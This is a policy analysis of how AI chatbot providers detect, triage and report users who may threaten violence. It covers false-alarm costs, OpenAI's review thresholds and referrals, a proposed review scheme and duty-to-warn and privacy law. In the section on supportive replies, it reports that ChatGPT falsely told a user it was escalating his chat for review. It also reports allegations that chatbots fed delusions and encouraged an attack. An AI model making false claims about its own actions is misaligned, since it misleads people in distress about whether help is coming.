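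The study is preliminary, covers one county and does not measure the effect in the clearest cases, where hospitalisation may well save lives. The effect was not statistically significant among people referred by the police, but the researchers explain in a reply to a comment on Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025) that there were too few of these cases to rule out an effect. Many patients say afterwards that they are grateful for the protection, according to MDedge. But the people a provider refers because of ambiguous chats are likely to be judgement-call cases, the group for which the study found harm.

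Suppose one false referral in seven led to involuntary hospitalisation, as in Polk County, and each hospitalisation raised the risk of death by 1 percentage point. If each death took away 40 years of life, the average loss per false referral would be about three weeks, not counting the harm from lost jobs, fear or arrests. That is far below the limit of 2.4 years for referrals after human review, but much closer to the seven-week limit for referrals without it. If attacks killed only one person on average, the limit for referrals without human review would clearly fall below the harm from the average false referral.

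This calculation probably overstates the deaths, because the Pittsburgh patients were already at high risk and a novelist visited by the police is unlikely to end up in hospital. But it suggests that how police and doctors respond can matter as much as the number of false alarms.

### Who bears the cost

False alarms would affect some groups of users more than others. Pollanen gives an example with two groups, in each of which 3% of people will be violent and a test catches 62% of them. The test counts recorded risk factors such as earlier arrests, and harmless members of one group have more of these because police watch that group more closely. The test wrongly flags 14.8% of them, compared with 1.1% of harmless people in the other group. As a result, 11% of the people flagged in the more closely watched group will be violent (the test's PPV), compared with 64% in the other.

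The numbers in this example are invented, but Pollanen finds a similar pattern in real data from Florida. A widely used tool wrongly labelled 14.2% of Black defendants as high risk for violence, compared with 4.9% of white defendants. A provider doesn't normally see arrest records, but the police will look at them if the provider refers a user. This new information could correct a mistake, but it may also make the mistake worse for people from heavily policed communities.

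People with mental illnesses may write more often about despair, death, voices or persecution, and a system that treats such topics as signs of danger will flag more of these people even if they are no more likely to attack. False alarms can also have more serious consequences for them, because officers who find someone distressed may take them to hospital. Minors write jokes and violent stories on accounts that adults monitor, and schools can exclude them for words that would have few consequences for an adult.

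A provider could measure some of this by comparing how often reviewers dismiss flags on different groups of users. But it would need to know users' age, health or ethnicity, and collecting that information creates its own privacy risk.

### The cost of a missed attack

It can be reasonable to accept hundreds of unnecessary police conversations for a realistic chance of preventing an attack with losses like those in Tumbler Ridge.

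Every extra check also misses some attackers. In the worked example, 27 of the 100 attackers revealed something to the chatbot but were never referred to the police. The human reviewer cleared eight of them, along with about 11,400 harmless users. Skipping the human review would be justified only if referring an attacker did about 1,400 times as much good as referring a harmless person does harm.

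A woman's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges a miss of this kind. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, OpenAI's tools flagged her alleged stalker's account for "mass casualty weapons", but the company restored his access after a human review. She later reported him to OpenAI herself. Police eventually arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The flag does not prove that he was planning an attack, but if the allegations are accurate, the reviewer was wrong to dismiss it.

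Some apparent false alarms may be attacks that somebody prevented. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation (2026)* describes this problem in software that predicts domestic violence. If the police step in and no violence follows, the case usually appears in the data as low-risk, with no record of the intervention. If all 73 true referrals in the worked example prevented an attack, the provider's records would show 673 referrals and no attackers. A low rate of confirmed threats is therefore only weak evidence that referrals are useless, though it is not evidence that they work.

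A provider's own interests can also move its reporting threshold away from the one that is best for everyone else. It faces lawsuits and bad publicity if it fails to report a user who then carries out an attack, while a mistaken referral mostly harms the user. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may similarly lead doctors to hospitalise too many people. Before Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had less reason to expect that anyone would learn of a report it hadn't made. Now it has a strong reason to report doubtful cases. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, but no one can tell whether it reports too many without knowing the outcomes of its referrals.

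## How human reviewers could rank and resolve flagged cases

When automated checks flag a conversation, a reviewer has to read it, judge how urgent it is and decide what to do. This triage is the first point at which a person can notice that a threat is a line from a novel, or that a polite request for help is less innocent than it looks.

### How OpenAI sorts cases

Under the procedure OpenAI described in April 2026, a trained reviewer reads the flagged activity with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it a low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for a closer look. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the overall risk using "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI bans users who break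 its rules on violence, lets them appeal, and notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

The post does not list the structured criteria, set a time limit for any stage, or identify who makes the final referral decision. These details matter most in close cases like Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's employees disagreed.

A threat assessor would approve of the attention to context and to behaviour over time. But OpenAI's reviewers have to judge both whether a user broke the rules and whether the user is dangerous, and the answers can differ. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a hundred gory insults has probably broken the rules but may not be dangerous. The man from the garden centre broke no rules by asking for help with some letters and finding a new home for his dog, so a reviewer who started with the rules could close his case in a minute. Threat assessment starts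 with whether the person is moving towards an attack, and a broken rule is at most one piece of evidence about that.

### How the threshold changed

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* set out the company's earlier threshold for telling the police. A small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer a case to the police if it found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The company did not refer self-harm cases, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* described the same policy that October.

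By February 2026 the criteria were looser. O'Leary wrote that users might pose a "potential risk of imminent violence" even if they never discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She also promised OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect violent activity, which could change how many cases reach reviewers. The April post keeps the flexible criteria and says OpenAI notifies the police when the risk is imminent and credible, whereas the 2025 policy said only that the company "may" refer such cases.

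As written, the new criteria still require imminence, which would exclude the Tumbler Ridge account because OpenAI banned it eight months before the attack. Yet O'Leary says the company would now report that account. Either reviewers interpret "imminent" loosely, or a "potential risk" of imminent violence is enough, a standard that could cover many people who write angrily about someone they know. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same conversation qualifies. Imminence is more useful for deciding how fast a provider should act than whether it should act.

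### What is known about the referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. As Rijo points out, it did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to news reports about two cases. In one, Correio Braziliense (2026) reports that police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old man accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. OpenAI had given the man's chat records to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. According to Rijo, the man had allegedly discussed the plan for two months and had also talked about attacking police officers. He spent 54 days in custody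 and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

Those dates put the arrest in June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter began, and it is not one of the 200. The case may still show that a referral can protect a child, but the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. This objection is serious because the replies could show whether the chatbot encouraged him or raised an idea first, and without them nobody can tell what a short answer such as "yes, do that" refers to.

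The other report concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. This appears to be the case in *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database. A man repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill and sexually assault his former girlfriend, and OpenAI told the FBI. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* adds that he had repeatedly called and texted her. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

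The Florida case is the better evidence that a referral helped. The man admitted the offences, he was already harassing the woman outside the chat, and the court ordered him to stop contacting her. The OECD entry on the case says the referral prevented physical harm, and OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) says the same about the referral in Brazil. Both claims go too far, because nobody knows whether either man would have attacked. Both entries are AI-generated summaries of news coverage.

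Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* describes a third case, in which a 37-year-old Frenchman asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI alerted the French authorities, and a police tactical unit arrested him in April 2026. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing beyond asking an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalised against his will after his release from custody. He may have needed treatment, but arranging it without a tactical unit would have been less frightening for him.

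Three cases that reached the news cannot show how the other referrals turned out.

### A small team and a long queue

Reviewers may not have time to apply any criteria carefully. The Pulitzer Center-supported article *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

A reviewer who spent five seconds on each of the Florida State student's 13,000 messages would need 18 hours to read them all. If the software passed 12,000 accounts a week to reviewers and they spent 15 minutes on each, the reading would take 3,000 hours, or full-time work for 75 people, not including any in-depth investigation.

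Software can reduce how much reviewers have to read by picking out the relevant messages. OpenAI already produces "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context for responding safely in sensitive conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. That is probably good enough to make a chatbot more cautious, but a reviewer considering sending the police to someone's home should check the original messages.

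Much less is public about how other providers review cases. Claude's safety systems flagged an alleged threat to a Florida sheriff's office, and Snapchat reported a girl's joke to the FBI. Neither case shows what criteria the company used or whether anyone trained in threat assessment was involved.

### Questions, levels and a written record

The scheme below is one way a provider could apply the structured professional judgement that threat assessors use. Nobody has tested the scheme, and its time limits are guesses at what a well-staffed provider could manage.

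The reviewer should first establish whose violence the conversation is about. The user may be writing about a fictional character's violence, describing an intrusive thought that horrifies them, or reporting threats from a former partner. A user who has been threatened may need urgent help as a possible victim. If the violence might be the user's own, the reviewer answers seven questions.

| Question | What the reviewer looks for |
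|---|---|
| Target | A real person, group or place that someone could identify |
| Grievance | A wrong that the user blames on the target, especially if it is taking over the conversations |
| Steps taken | Research, planning or preparation, following the target, or a first act of violence |
| Access to means | Whether the user has, or is trying to get, what an attack would require |
| Timing | A date, a deadline, a coming event or a sudden burst of activity |
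| Last-resort language | Despair, goodbyes, or a belief that only violence is left |
| Protective factors | Trusted people, plans for the future, treatment, or doubts about violence |

Each answer is yes, no or unknown, and every yes needs a quotation from the chat. Reviewers must not treat "unknown" as "no", because a user who never mentions a gun may still own one. Steps taken toward violence and last-resort language should count for more than a violent statement, since pathway and last resort behaviour separated attackers from others in most of the comparison studies. Protective factors are harder to weigh. They are a good reason to choose a gentler response, but reviewers should not use them to dismiss clear preparations.

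The answers place the case at one of four levels. The time limit starts when the software flags the case, so time spent unread in the queue counts toward it.

| Level | Typical case | Who decides | Time limit | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An innocent reading fits everything, or the user is only venting | One reviewer | 3 days | Close the case |
| Moderate | Violent ideas about a real target, but no steps and no urgency | Two reviewers | 24 hours | Stricter answers, and another look in two weeks |
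| High | A target or grievance, with possible steps or last-resort language | A threat assessment specialist | 4 hours | Direct questions to the user, contact with a parent or trusted person, or a referral |
| Immediate | Signs that an attack could come within hours or days | The investigator on call | 30 minutes | An emergency call to the police |

A case can be rated high without being imminent, since a first leak can come months or years before an attack. The short time limits for review are meant for cases like that of the Florida State student, who expressed despair only hours before the shooting. To meet those limits, the software would have to move such conversations to the front of the queue, and the provider would need staff at night and on weekends.

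If two reviewers disagree, the case should be escalated until a specialist has looked at it. The specialist should be independent of the teams that handle publicity, policy and sales. An executive might still overrule a recommendation to call the police, but would have to sign a written explanation. A signed explanation from June 2025 might have settled the dispute over who decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account.

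The written record can be short, but it needs to include the seven answers with their quotations, the most plausible innocent explanation, the level, the decision, the names of those who made it, any dissent, and a date for the next review. Reviewers could then recognise a user they had already cleared, and the provider could give the same files to two reviewers to measure how often they agree. The records would be sensitive, so the provider should delete those of low-level cases after a fixed period.

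### Three invented cases

In the first case, a 16-year-old girl has spent three weeks writing a story in which a narrator who shares her first name attacks her real school. Between chapters she asks about pacing and a summer writing course, and mentions that a friend is reading the drafts. The second case is the man from the garden centre. In the third, a man writes on a Thursday evening that his former wife won't make it to Friday's custody hearing. He has followed her home twice this week and hit his brother for the first time. He says that he owns a gun and has nothing left to lose.

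| Question | The girl | The dismissed worker | The former husband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Her school, in fiction | His manager, whom he has never threatened | His former wife |
| Grievance | None outside the story | His dismissal | The custody case |
| Steps taken | None | Possibly, the question about Monday breakfasts | Following her, and a first assault |
| Access to means | Unknown | Unknown | Says he owns a gun |
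| Timing | None | Possibly Monday | Friday morning |
| Last-resort language | None | Possibly, the dog and the letter | Yes |
| Protective factors | A friend, and a course she wants to take | A sister he cares about | None in the chat |
| Level | Moderate | High | Immediate |

The girl's case ranks above low because of the real school and the narrator's name. Two reviewers agree to make the chatbot's answers more cautious and to review the case again in two weeks. They don't tell her parents or the police, because they have only a story. If she began asking practical questions about the school outside the story, the case would rank high.

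The dismissed worker's case is the hardest of the three. Even on generous assumptions, the estimated odds that he was planning an attack were about 1 to 1,400, too low to justify sending the police on that ground alone. Suicide is much more common than planned murder and would explain the dog and the letter just as well. The specialist could have the chatbot ask him how he is and whether he is thinking of hurting himself or anyone else, and give him a crisis line number. She would decide again after he answered, and before Monday even if he hadn't. She could probably close the case if he wrote that he was emigrating on Tuesday, but would treat it as immediate if he wrote that his manager would be sorry by then.

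The former husband's case takes a few minutes. He may be inventing all of it, but the investigator on call can't wait to find out. The investigator calls the police, tells them who the former wife is so that they can warn her, and sends them both sides of the conversation.

### What only a threat assessment team can find out

The provider in the third case doesn't know whether there is a custody hearing on Friday. The police could check that with a phone call. They could also find out whether the man has a gun licence, whether his former wife has reported him before, and whether his brother was injured. The chat includes these facts only if the man mentioned them, and he may have lied.

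A threat assessment team can also ask a sister, a coworker and a doctor what they have seen and compare their accounts. It can visit the person and check the protective factors. For example, the dismissed worker may be fond of his sister, but she might say they haven't spoken for a year. The team can stay in touch with the person for months, while a provider loses sight of anyone who switches to another chatbot.

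There is a strong case for leaving the questioning of a user's relatives to people who already have the authority and training to do it. If a provider hired its own specialists to phone relatives, they would reveal private conversations to people the user didn't choose, often because of a false alarm. The relative might also be the target.

The provider has a dated record of things the person may have told nobody else. A good referral would include the relevant messages from both the user and the chatbot, and list what the provider doesn't know. It should also mention any sign of suicidal thoughts or delusions, because that could affect whom the police send. The officers in Strasbourg might have chosen a calmer approach if they had known from the start that they were probably dealing with a sick man who had no weapon.

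### Choosing a response

Responses range from a supportive reply by the chatbot to involving the police as a last resort. A supportive reply takes almost no resources, so a provider can offer it to everyone who writes about hurting people, including the thousands who never would. OpenAI reports that safety summaries improved the safety of its default model's responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. This figure measures the chatbot's replies, not what users did afterwards, and because it is a percentage improvement, it doesn't show how many replies are still unsafe.

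Tests with teenage accounts were less encouraging. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media published in October 2026, found that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the moments when it should have directed a user to crisis help. The tests covered mental health, not violence.

A supportive reply also has to be truthful. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the chats of a man whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions. When he asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely told him it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. Someone who confesses a violent plan and gets the same answer may think help is coming and stop looking for it.

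The next step is to give stricter answers. Under measures OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will give every user less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, and will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that people can still ask about the effects on victims or how to spot warning signs. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems even if nothing they write suggests violence.

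These limits seem sensible, since attackers often study their predecessors and a history student loses little. There is no evidence yet that the limits prevent attacks, and much of the information is available elsewhere. The teenage limits also depend on OpenAI knowing who is a teenager. In the institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after the testers told ChatGPT they were 13.

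Ending a chat is more drastic. OpenAI plans to automatically end chats fixated on violence, and may then pause the user's account, for all users and not only teenagers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Ending a chat stops the chatbot from continuing to feed an obsession, but it may also cut off a desperate person in the middle of a confession, and the person can open another chatbot. OpenAI has published no figures on ended chats or paused accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Automatic endings would be safer if the system always gave the user a crisis number and sent the conversation to a reviewer.

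A ban takes away a tool that may be helping someone plan harm, and courts sometimes order one. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep the alleged stalker's account locked for several weeks. OpenAI had earlier restored the account after a human review, and the woman suing feared that he would use ChatGPT to plan more threats as soon as he could.

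The main objection to a ban, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, is that the provider may lose sight of what the person does next. Leaving the account open just to watch it is also risky, because the chatbot may keep helping or encouraging the person. The best compromise is probably never to make a ban the only response to a high-level case. If someone is too dangerous to keep as a customer, the specialist should have to decide at the same time who else needs to know.

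A parent can do things a provider can't, such as sitting down with a teenager that evening or locking up the family's guns. OpenAI lets parents link their account to their teenager's, and can alert them if its software and reviewers detect acute distress. Since July 2026 it has also told parents when it closes a linked account for violating its rules on violence, and it is working on a similar alert for paused accounts.

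The alerts have often failed to arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, which suggests that alerts depend more on a teenager's history than on how serious a message is. In November, a campaign group tested ChatGPT with simulated children and found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all crisis cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

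Neither test covered threats to other people, and OpenAI may handle those differently. If it doesn't, a system that waits for weeks of history might detect a slowly growing grievance but would miss a teenager who opens an account on Monday and plans to attack on Friday.

OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user might need support. This is a good idea for users who are lonely or suicidal, but when the concern is violence, a reviewer must first check that the contact isn't the target. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed her mother, and many adults who threaten a partner would have named that partner as their contact.

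Crisis workers are unarmed and trained to listen to desperate people. ChatGPT can already show users local helplines, and O'Leary promised to make these more specific to the user's region. But the user has to make the call, which someone frightened by their own thoughts may well do, but someone who has decided to kill probably won't.

That leaves police referral for people who seem dangerous and won't seek help. It has the best-documented success, the Florida case, but does the most harm when it goes wrong. A provider could reduce that harm by saying in each non-urgent referral that it is asking for an assessment, not reporting a crime. It should also ask the police afterwards what they found. OpenAI would learn more about its threshold from even a one-word answer for each of the 200 referrals ("harmless", "troubled", "dangerous") than from rereading the chats.

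## What the law requires and permits

A provider deciding whether to report a user has to know whether the law allows it to report and whether the law allows it to stay silent. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for therapists, email services and websites, and courts have only begun to apply them to chatbots. In the United States, the debate usually starts with Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, a fifty-year-old case about a psychologist.

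### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help get him committed. Officers detained him briefly, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The director of psychiatry then overruled the psychologist and ordered his notes destroyed. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

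Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) the Supreme Court of California ruled that their case against the therapists could go ahead. American common law generally does not oblige anyone to control another person or to warn the people that person endangers. It makes an exception for someone who has a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the victim, and the court decided that a therapist has one with a patient. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient seriously endangers somebody must therefore take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, calling the police or some other step. The campus police had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her.

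The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists can't be liable for failing to predict violence, because their predictions are wrong more often than right. The court answered that a therapist needs only the ordinary skill of the profession, and that a judgment is not negligent just because it turns out to be wrong. It called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It also recognised that patients make many threats and carry out few, so a therapist should break a confidence only when necessary to prevent harm, and then discreetly.

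Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He would not have held therapists liable for failing to predict violence, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting it.

Four years later the same court narrowed the duty. A county released a juvenile offender to his mother's home although he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he murdered a neighbour's son. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the majority held that the county did not have to warn the parents, the police or the offender's mother, because he had not said which child he meant. A duty to warn requires a threat to a "named or readily identifiable victim or group of victims".

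The majority's reasons included a base-rate calculation from a law review. If one person in 1,000 will kill, and a test is 95% accurate for killers and harmless people alike, testing 100,000 people will correctly identify 95 killers and wrongly flag 4,995 harmless people. The majority also feared that general warnings would become less effective if they were frequent, and thought that telling the police would achieve little unless the police had a duty to act.

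Justice Mathew Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He pointed out that the calculation came from an argument about locking people up, while this case was about a warning. A mother who knew of the threat, he added, might have watched her son more closely. In his view, whether anyone can identify the victim affects which precaution is reasonable, but doesn't settle whether the defendant has to take one.

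Most American states have since adopted some version of the rule. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit it, and four with no such rule. Other surveys give different totals, partly because courts in some states have only hinted at a duty. California rewrote its statute in 2013, and *No duty to warn in California* argues that the duty there is now only to protect. A therapist can meet it by notifying both the victim and the police. A therapist who chooses another course is liable only if that choice was negligent.

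### Whether a provider is like a therapist

Some of the reasons for holding the therapist responsible also apply to a provider. It may be the only party that knows of a plan, and it can close the user's account or call the police. Lior argues that a duty would be easier to justify for a provider than for a therapist, because therapists have strict confidentiality obligations and American technology companies have few. Users might reply that weak privacy law is a reason to give them more protection, and Lior concedes that critics often call the weakness of that law a failure.

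The main difficulty in applying *Tarasoff* to an AI company is showing a special relationship. The court in *Tarasoff* left open whether foreseeable harm alone could create a duty, but in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) it held that a plaintiff must first show a special relationship or some other source of a duty to act. A therapist accepts a limited number of patients and talks to each of them, whereas OpenAI has more than a billion users and its employees have looked at the conversations of very few of them. If OpenAI had a special relationship with all of its users, the requirement would no longer limit the duty to act.

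It is easier to argue that the relationship begins when an employee reviews a particular account. *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) proposes a narrow duty that would apply only after software has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it. This duty would have covered the account OpenAI banned in June 2025 without requiring the company to read anyone else's chats.

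Professional judgement is also a weaker basis for a duty here. A court can ask what a competent psychologist would have concluded about Poddar, because psychologists have training, licences and a literature. Chatbot reviewers don't belong to an established profession, so a court has no comparable standard for judging them. It could compare providers' procedures, but providers publish little about them, and if all providers are careless, a careless one will look normal.

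This matters less if the reviewers predicted violence. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees believed the user posed a credible threat. If they can prove it, their case will resemble *Tarasoff*, where the therapists had allegedly predicted the violence correctly and the dispute was about what they did next. The case might then satisfy even Mosk's narrower rule. If the reviewers merely found the conversations disturbing, the plaintiffs will need to show that a competent reviewer would have seen the danger, which is much harder.

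The requirement of an identifiable victim could be the biggest obstacle for them. Nobody reading the mall scenarios from the first account could have known to warn the attacker's family or the school. Under *Thompson*, a provider would have a much clearer duty to the woman whose ex-husband says she won't make it to Friday's hearing. A duty limited this way would cover many threats against partners and colleagues but few mass shootings, where the stated target is often vague or wrong.

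*Thompson* concerned a public agency, and the court reasoned partly that legislators had accepted the risks of releasing offenders, so another court could decline to extend it to a technology company. However, in *Anthia Vu and Hung T. Vu v. The Singer Company*, a federal case against a private business, Judge Rothstein agreed that *Thompson* decided the outcome even though she thought its view of foreseeability was "myopic".

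### Whether duty-to-warn laws reduce homicide

*Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014), the best-known study of mandatory duty-to-warn laws, estimates that they raised a state's homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. If every state in a country of 250 million people had such a law, that would mean about 1,000 extra homicides a year.

States adopted different laws in different years, so Edwards could use a fixed-effects model to compare the change in homicide within a state after it adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that did not. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana having more murders than Vermont, and of changes that affect the whole country at once. *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), the earlier version of the study, uses data from 1981 to 2003.

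The proposed explanation is that a duty to warn discourages treatment that would have prevented violence. Therapists tell patients about the law, and patients then hide their violent thoughts or stay away. Therapists may also avoid patients who seem dangerous. Edwards cites one survey in which a quarter of therapists had noticed that patients were more reluctant to discuss violence, and a later one in which 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. He warns that therapists have a reason to exaggerate, since the law increases their liability.

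The direction of the effect is believable, but the size is hard to accept. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share were similar, a 5% rise in all homicides would equal half of the killings by that group. A law that many patients had never heard of would have had to change a great deal of behaviour. American homicide also rose and fell sharply in these years for reasons that differed between states, and a fixed-effects model can't remove their influence. Economists have since shown that such models can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over time.

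The study gives reason to doubt that duties to warn save many lives, but it is weak evidence that they cause a thousand deaths a year. Its findings are even harder to apply to chatbots. Someone who stops confiding in a therapist loses treatment, while someone who stops confiding in a chatbot may lose a comfort, a harmful influence or nothing much. He can also switch to an unmonitored chatbot, an option patients in 1985 did not have.

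### What a provider may disclose

Privacy laws generally restrict when companies can hand over personal messages, but they make exceptions for danger to life. The table lists the main rules.

| Law | Reporting a user to the police | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | Allowed in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | Whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot |
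| Canada's PIPEDA | Allowed in an emergency, or when a crime is about to happen | Whether an early and vague warning qualifies |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Allowed if the provider has a lawful basis | Which basis covers scanning everyone to find the dangerous few |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Required when a hosting service suspects a crime that threatens life or safety | Whether a chatbot is a hosting service |

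The Stored Communications Act, passed in 1986, generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from revealing their contents. A company may give the contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act does not require the company to do so.

Congress wrote the Act with email and data storage in mind. A chatbot also lets people send messages and keeps a copy, so the Act may cover it. But in a chat the provider's own software receives the message, and the recipient of a message is normally free to show it to others. The Act's protection for stored data may also fail if the provider has permission to use the data for other services. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, providers can report users more freely, but users also lose one of their main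 protections against government requests for their data.

The Act defines a government body as an American federal, state or local one, so the emergency exception, as worded, doesn't let a provider send chats directly to a foreign police force. This may be why OpenAI's warnings about the men in Brazil and France went through the FBI. To report directly to Canadian police, OpenAI would need another basis, such as consent that users gave when they accepted its terms.

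In Canada, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency threatening a person's life, health or security. The company must then promptly notify the person whose information it disclosed in writing, which could be dangerous if that person is planning an attack. Another provision, which doesn't require this notice, lets a company disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a past, ongoing or imminent crime.

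The American exception and the Canadian ones apply more clearly to an attack planned for Friday than to a troubling conversation in June. But under its looser criteria, OpenAI may want to report people whose cases are not clearly emergencies. A court would probably be lenient towards a company that acted in good faith to save lives, but the user could reasonably object that the law requires more than unease.

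Under the GDPR, a provider needs a lawful basis to process personal data. It can rely on protecting somebody's "vital interests" when a life is in danger, or on its own legitimate interests. Under the regulation's preamble, reporting possible crimes to the authorities counts as a legitimate interest. Searching everybody's chats for possible crimes is harder to justify. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court ruled that a private company can't, in principle, claim helping the police as its own legitimate interest in collecting users' data. A provider would have a stronger legal basis if another law required the report.

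Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act may apply to these conversations. It requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or courts of the country concerned when it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. If the service cannot tell which country that is, it can inform the authorities where it is based or Europol, the EU's police agency.

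Article 18 sets a lower threshold than OpenAI's. The provider needs only a suspicion, and the crime needs only to be likely, whereas OpenAI says it notifies the police when a risk is imminent and credible. If Article 18 applies to ChatGPT, the company may have to report some Europeans whom it would not report under its own policy. The Act defines hosting as storing user-provided information at the user's request. A saved chat history fits that description reasonably well, although ChatGPT writes half of it. But Article 18 applies only to what a provider already knows, and another article of the Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor.

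### Why a law that compels scanning could backfire

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a company that scans its own service for its own reasons, so police can normally use what the company finds. If Congress ordered every provider to scan chats for signs of violence, a defendant could argue that the provider had searched his chats for the government without a warrant.

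In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others. But it upheld the tests because they served public safety and not ordinary policing. Scanning private conversations to find people for the police to question would be harder to defend on that ground. If a judge ruled the scanning unlawful, prosecutors could lose the chats and any evidence the chats had led to. That might be all the evidence they had against someone who had planned an attack but not yet acted.

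Congress avoided this problem in its law on child sexual abuse material. American providers must report the material when they find it, but the statute explicitly does not require them to look for it. For that reason, courts have generally treated their scanning as voluntary. A law on threats could likewise require providers to report what they find without requiring them to search.

Human review also has a legal use, because police may usually look again at what a private party has already examined but need a warrant to go further. In United States v. Wilson (2021), a federal appeals court ruled against investigators who had opened images that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. The same problem could arise if a provider sends police a chat log that a classifier flagged but no one has read.

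### What the lawsuits argue

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make two kinds of argument. The first is that OpenAI knew of a danger and should have told the police, which depends on a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*. The second is that ChatGPT induced the attacker to carry out the shooting, which the suits filed in September allege, according to The Guardian (2026). A company that helps to create a danger owes ordinary care even without a special relationship, so the second argument avoids the plaintiffs' biggest legal problem. But it requires them to prove that the chatbot changed what she did.

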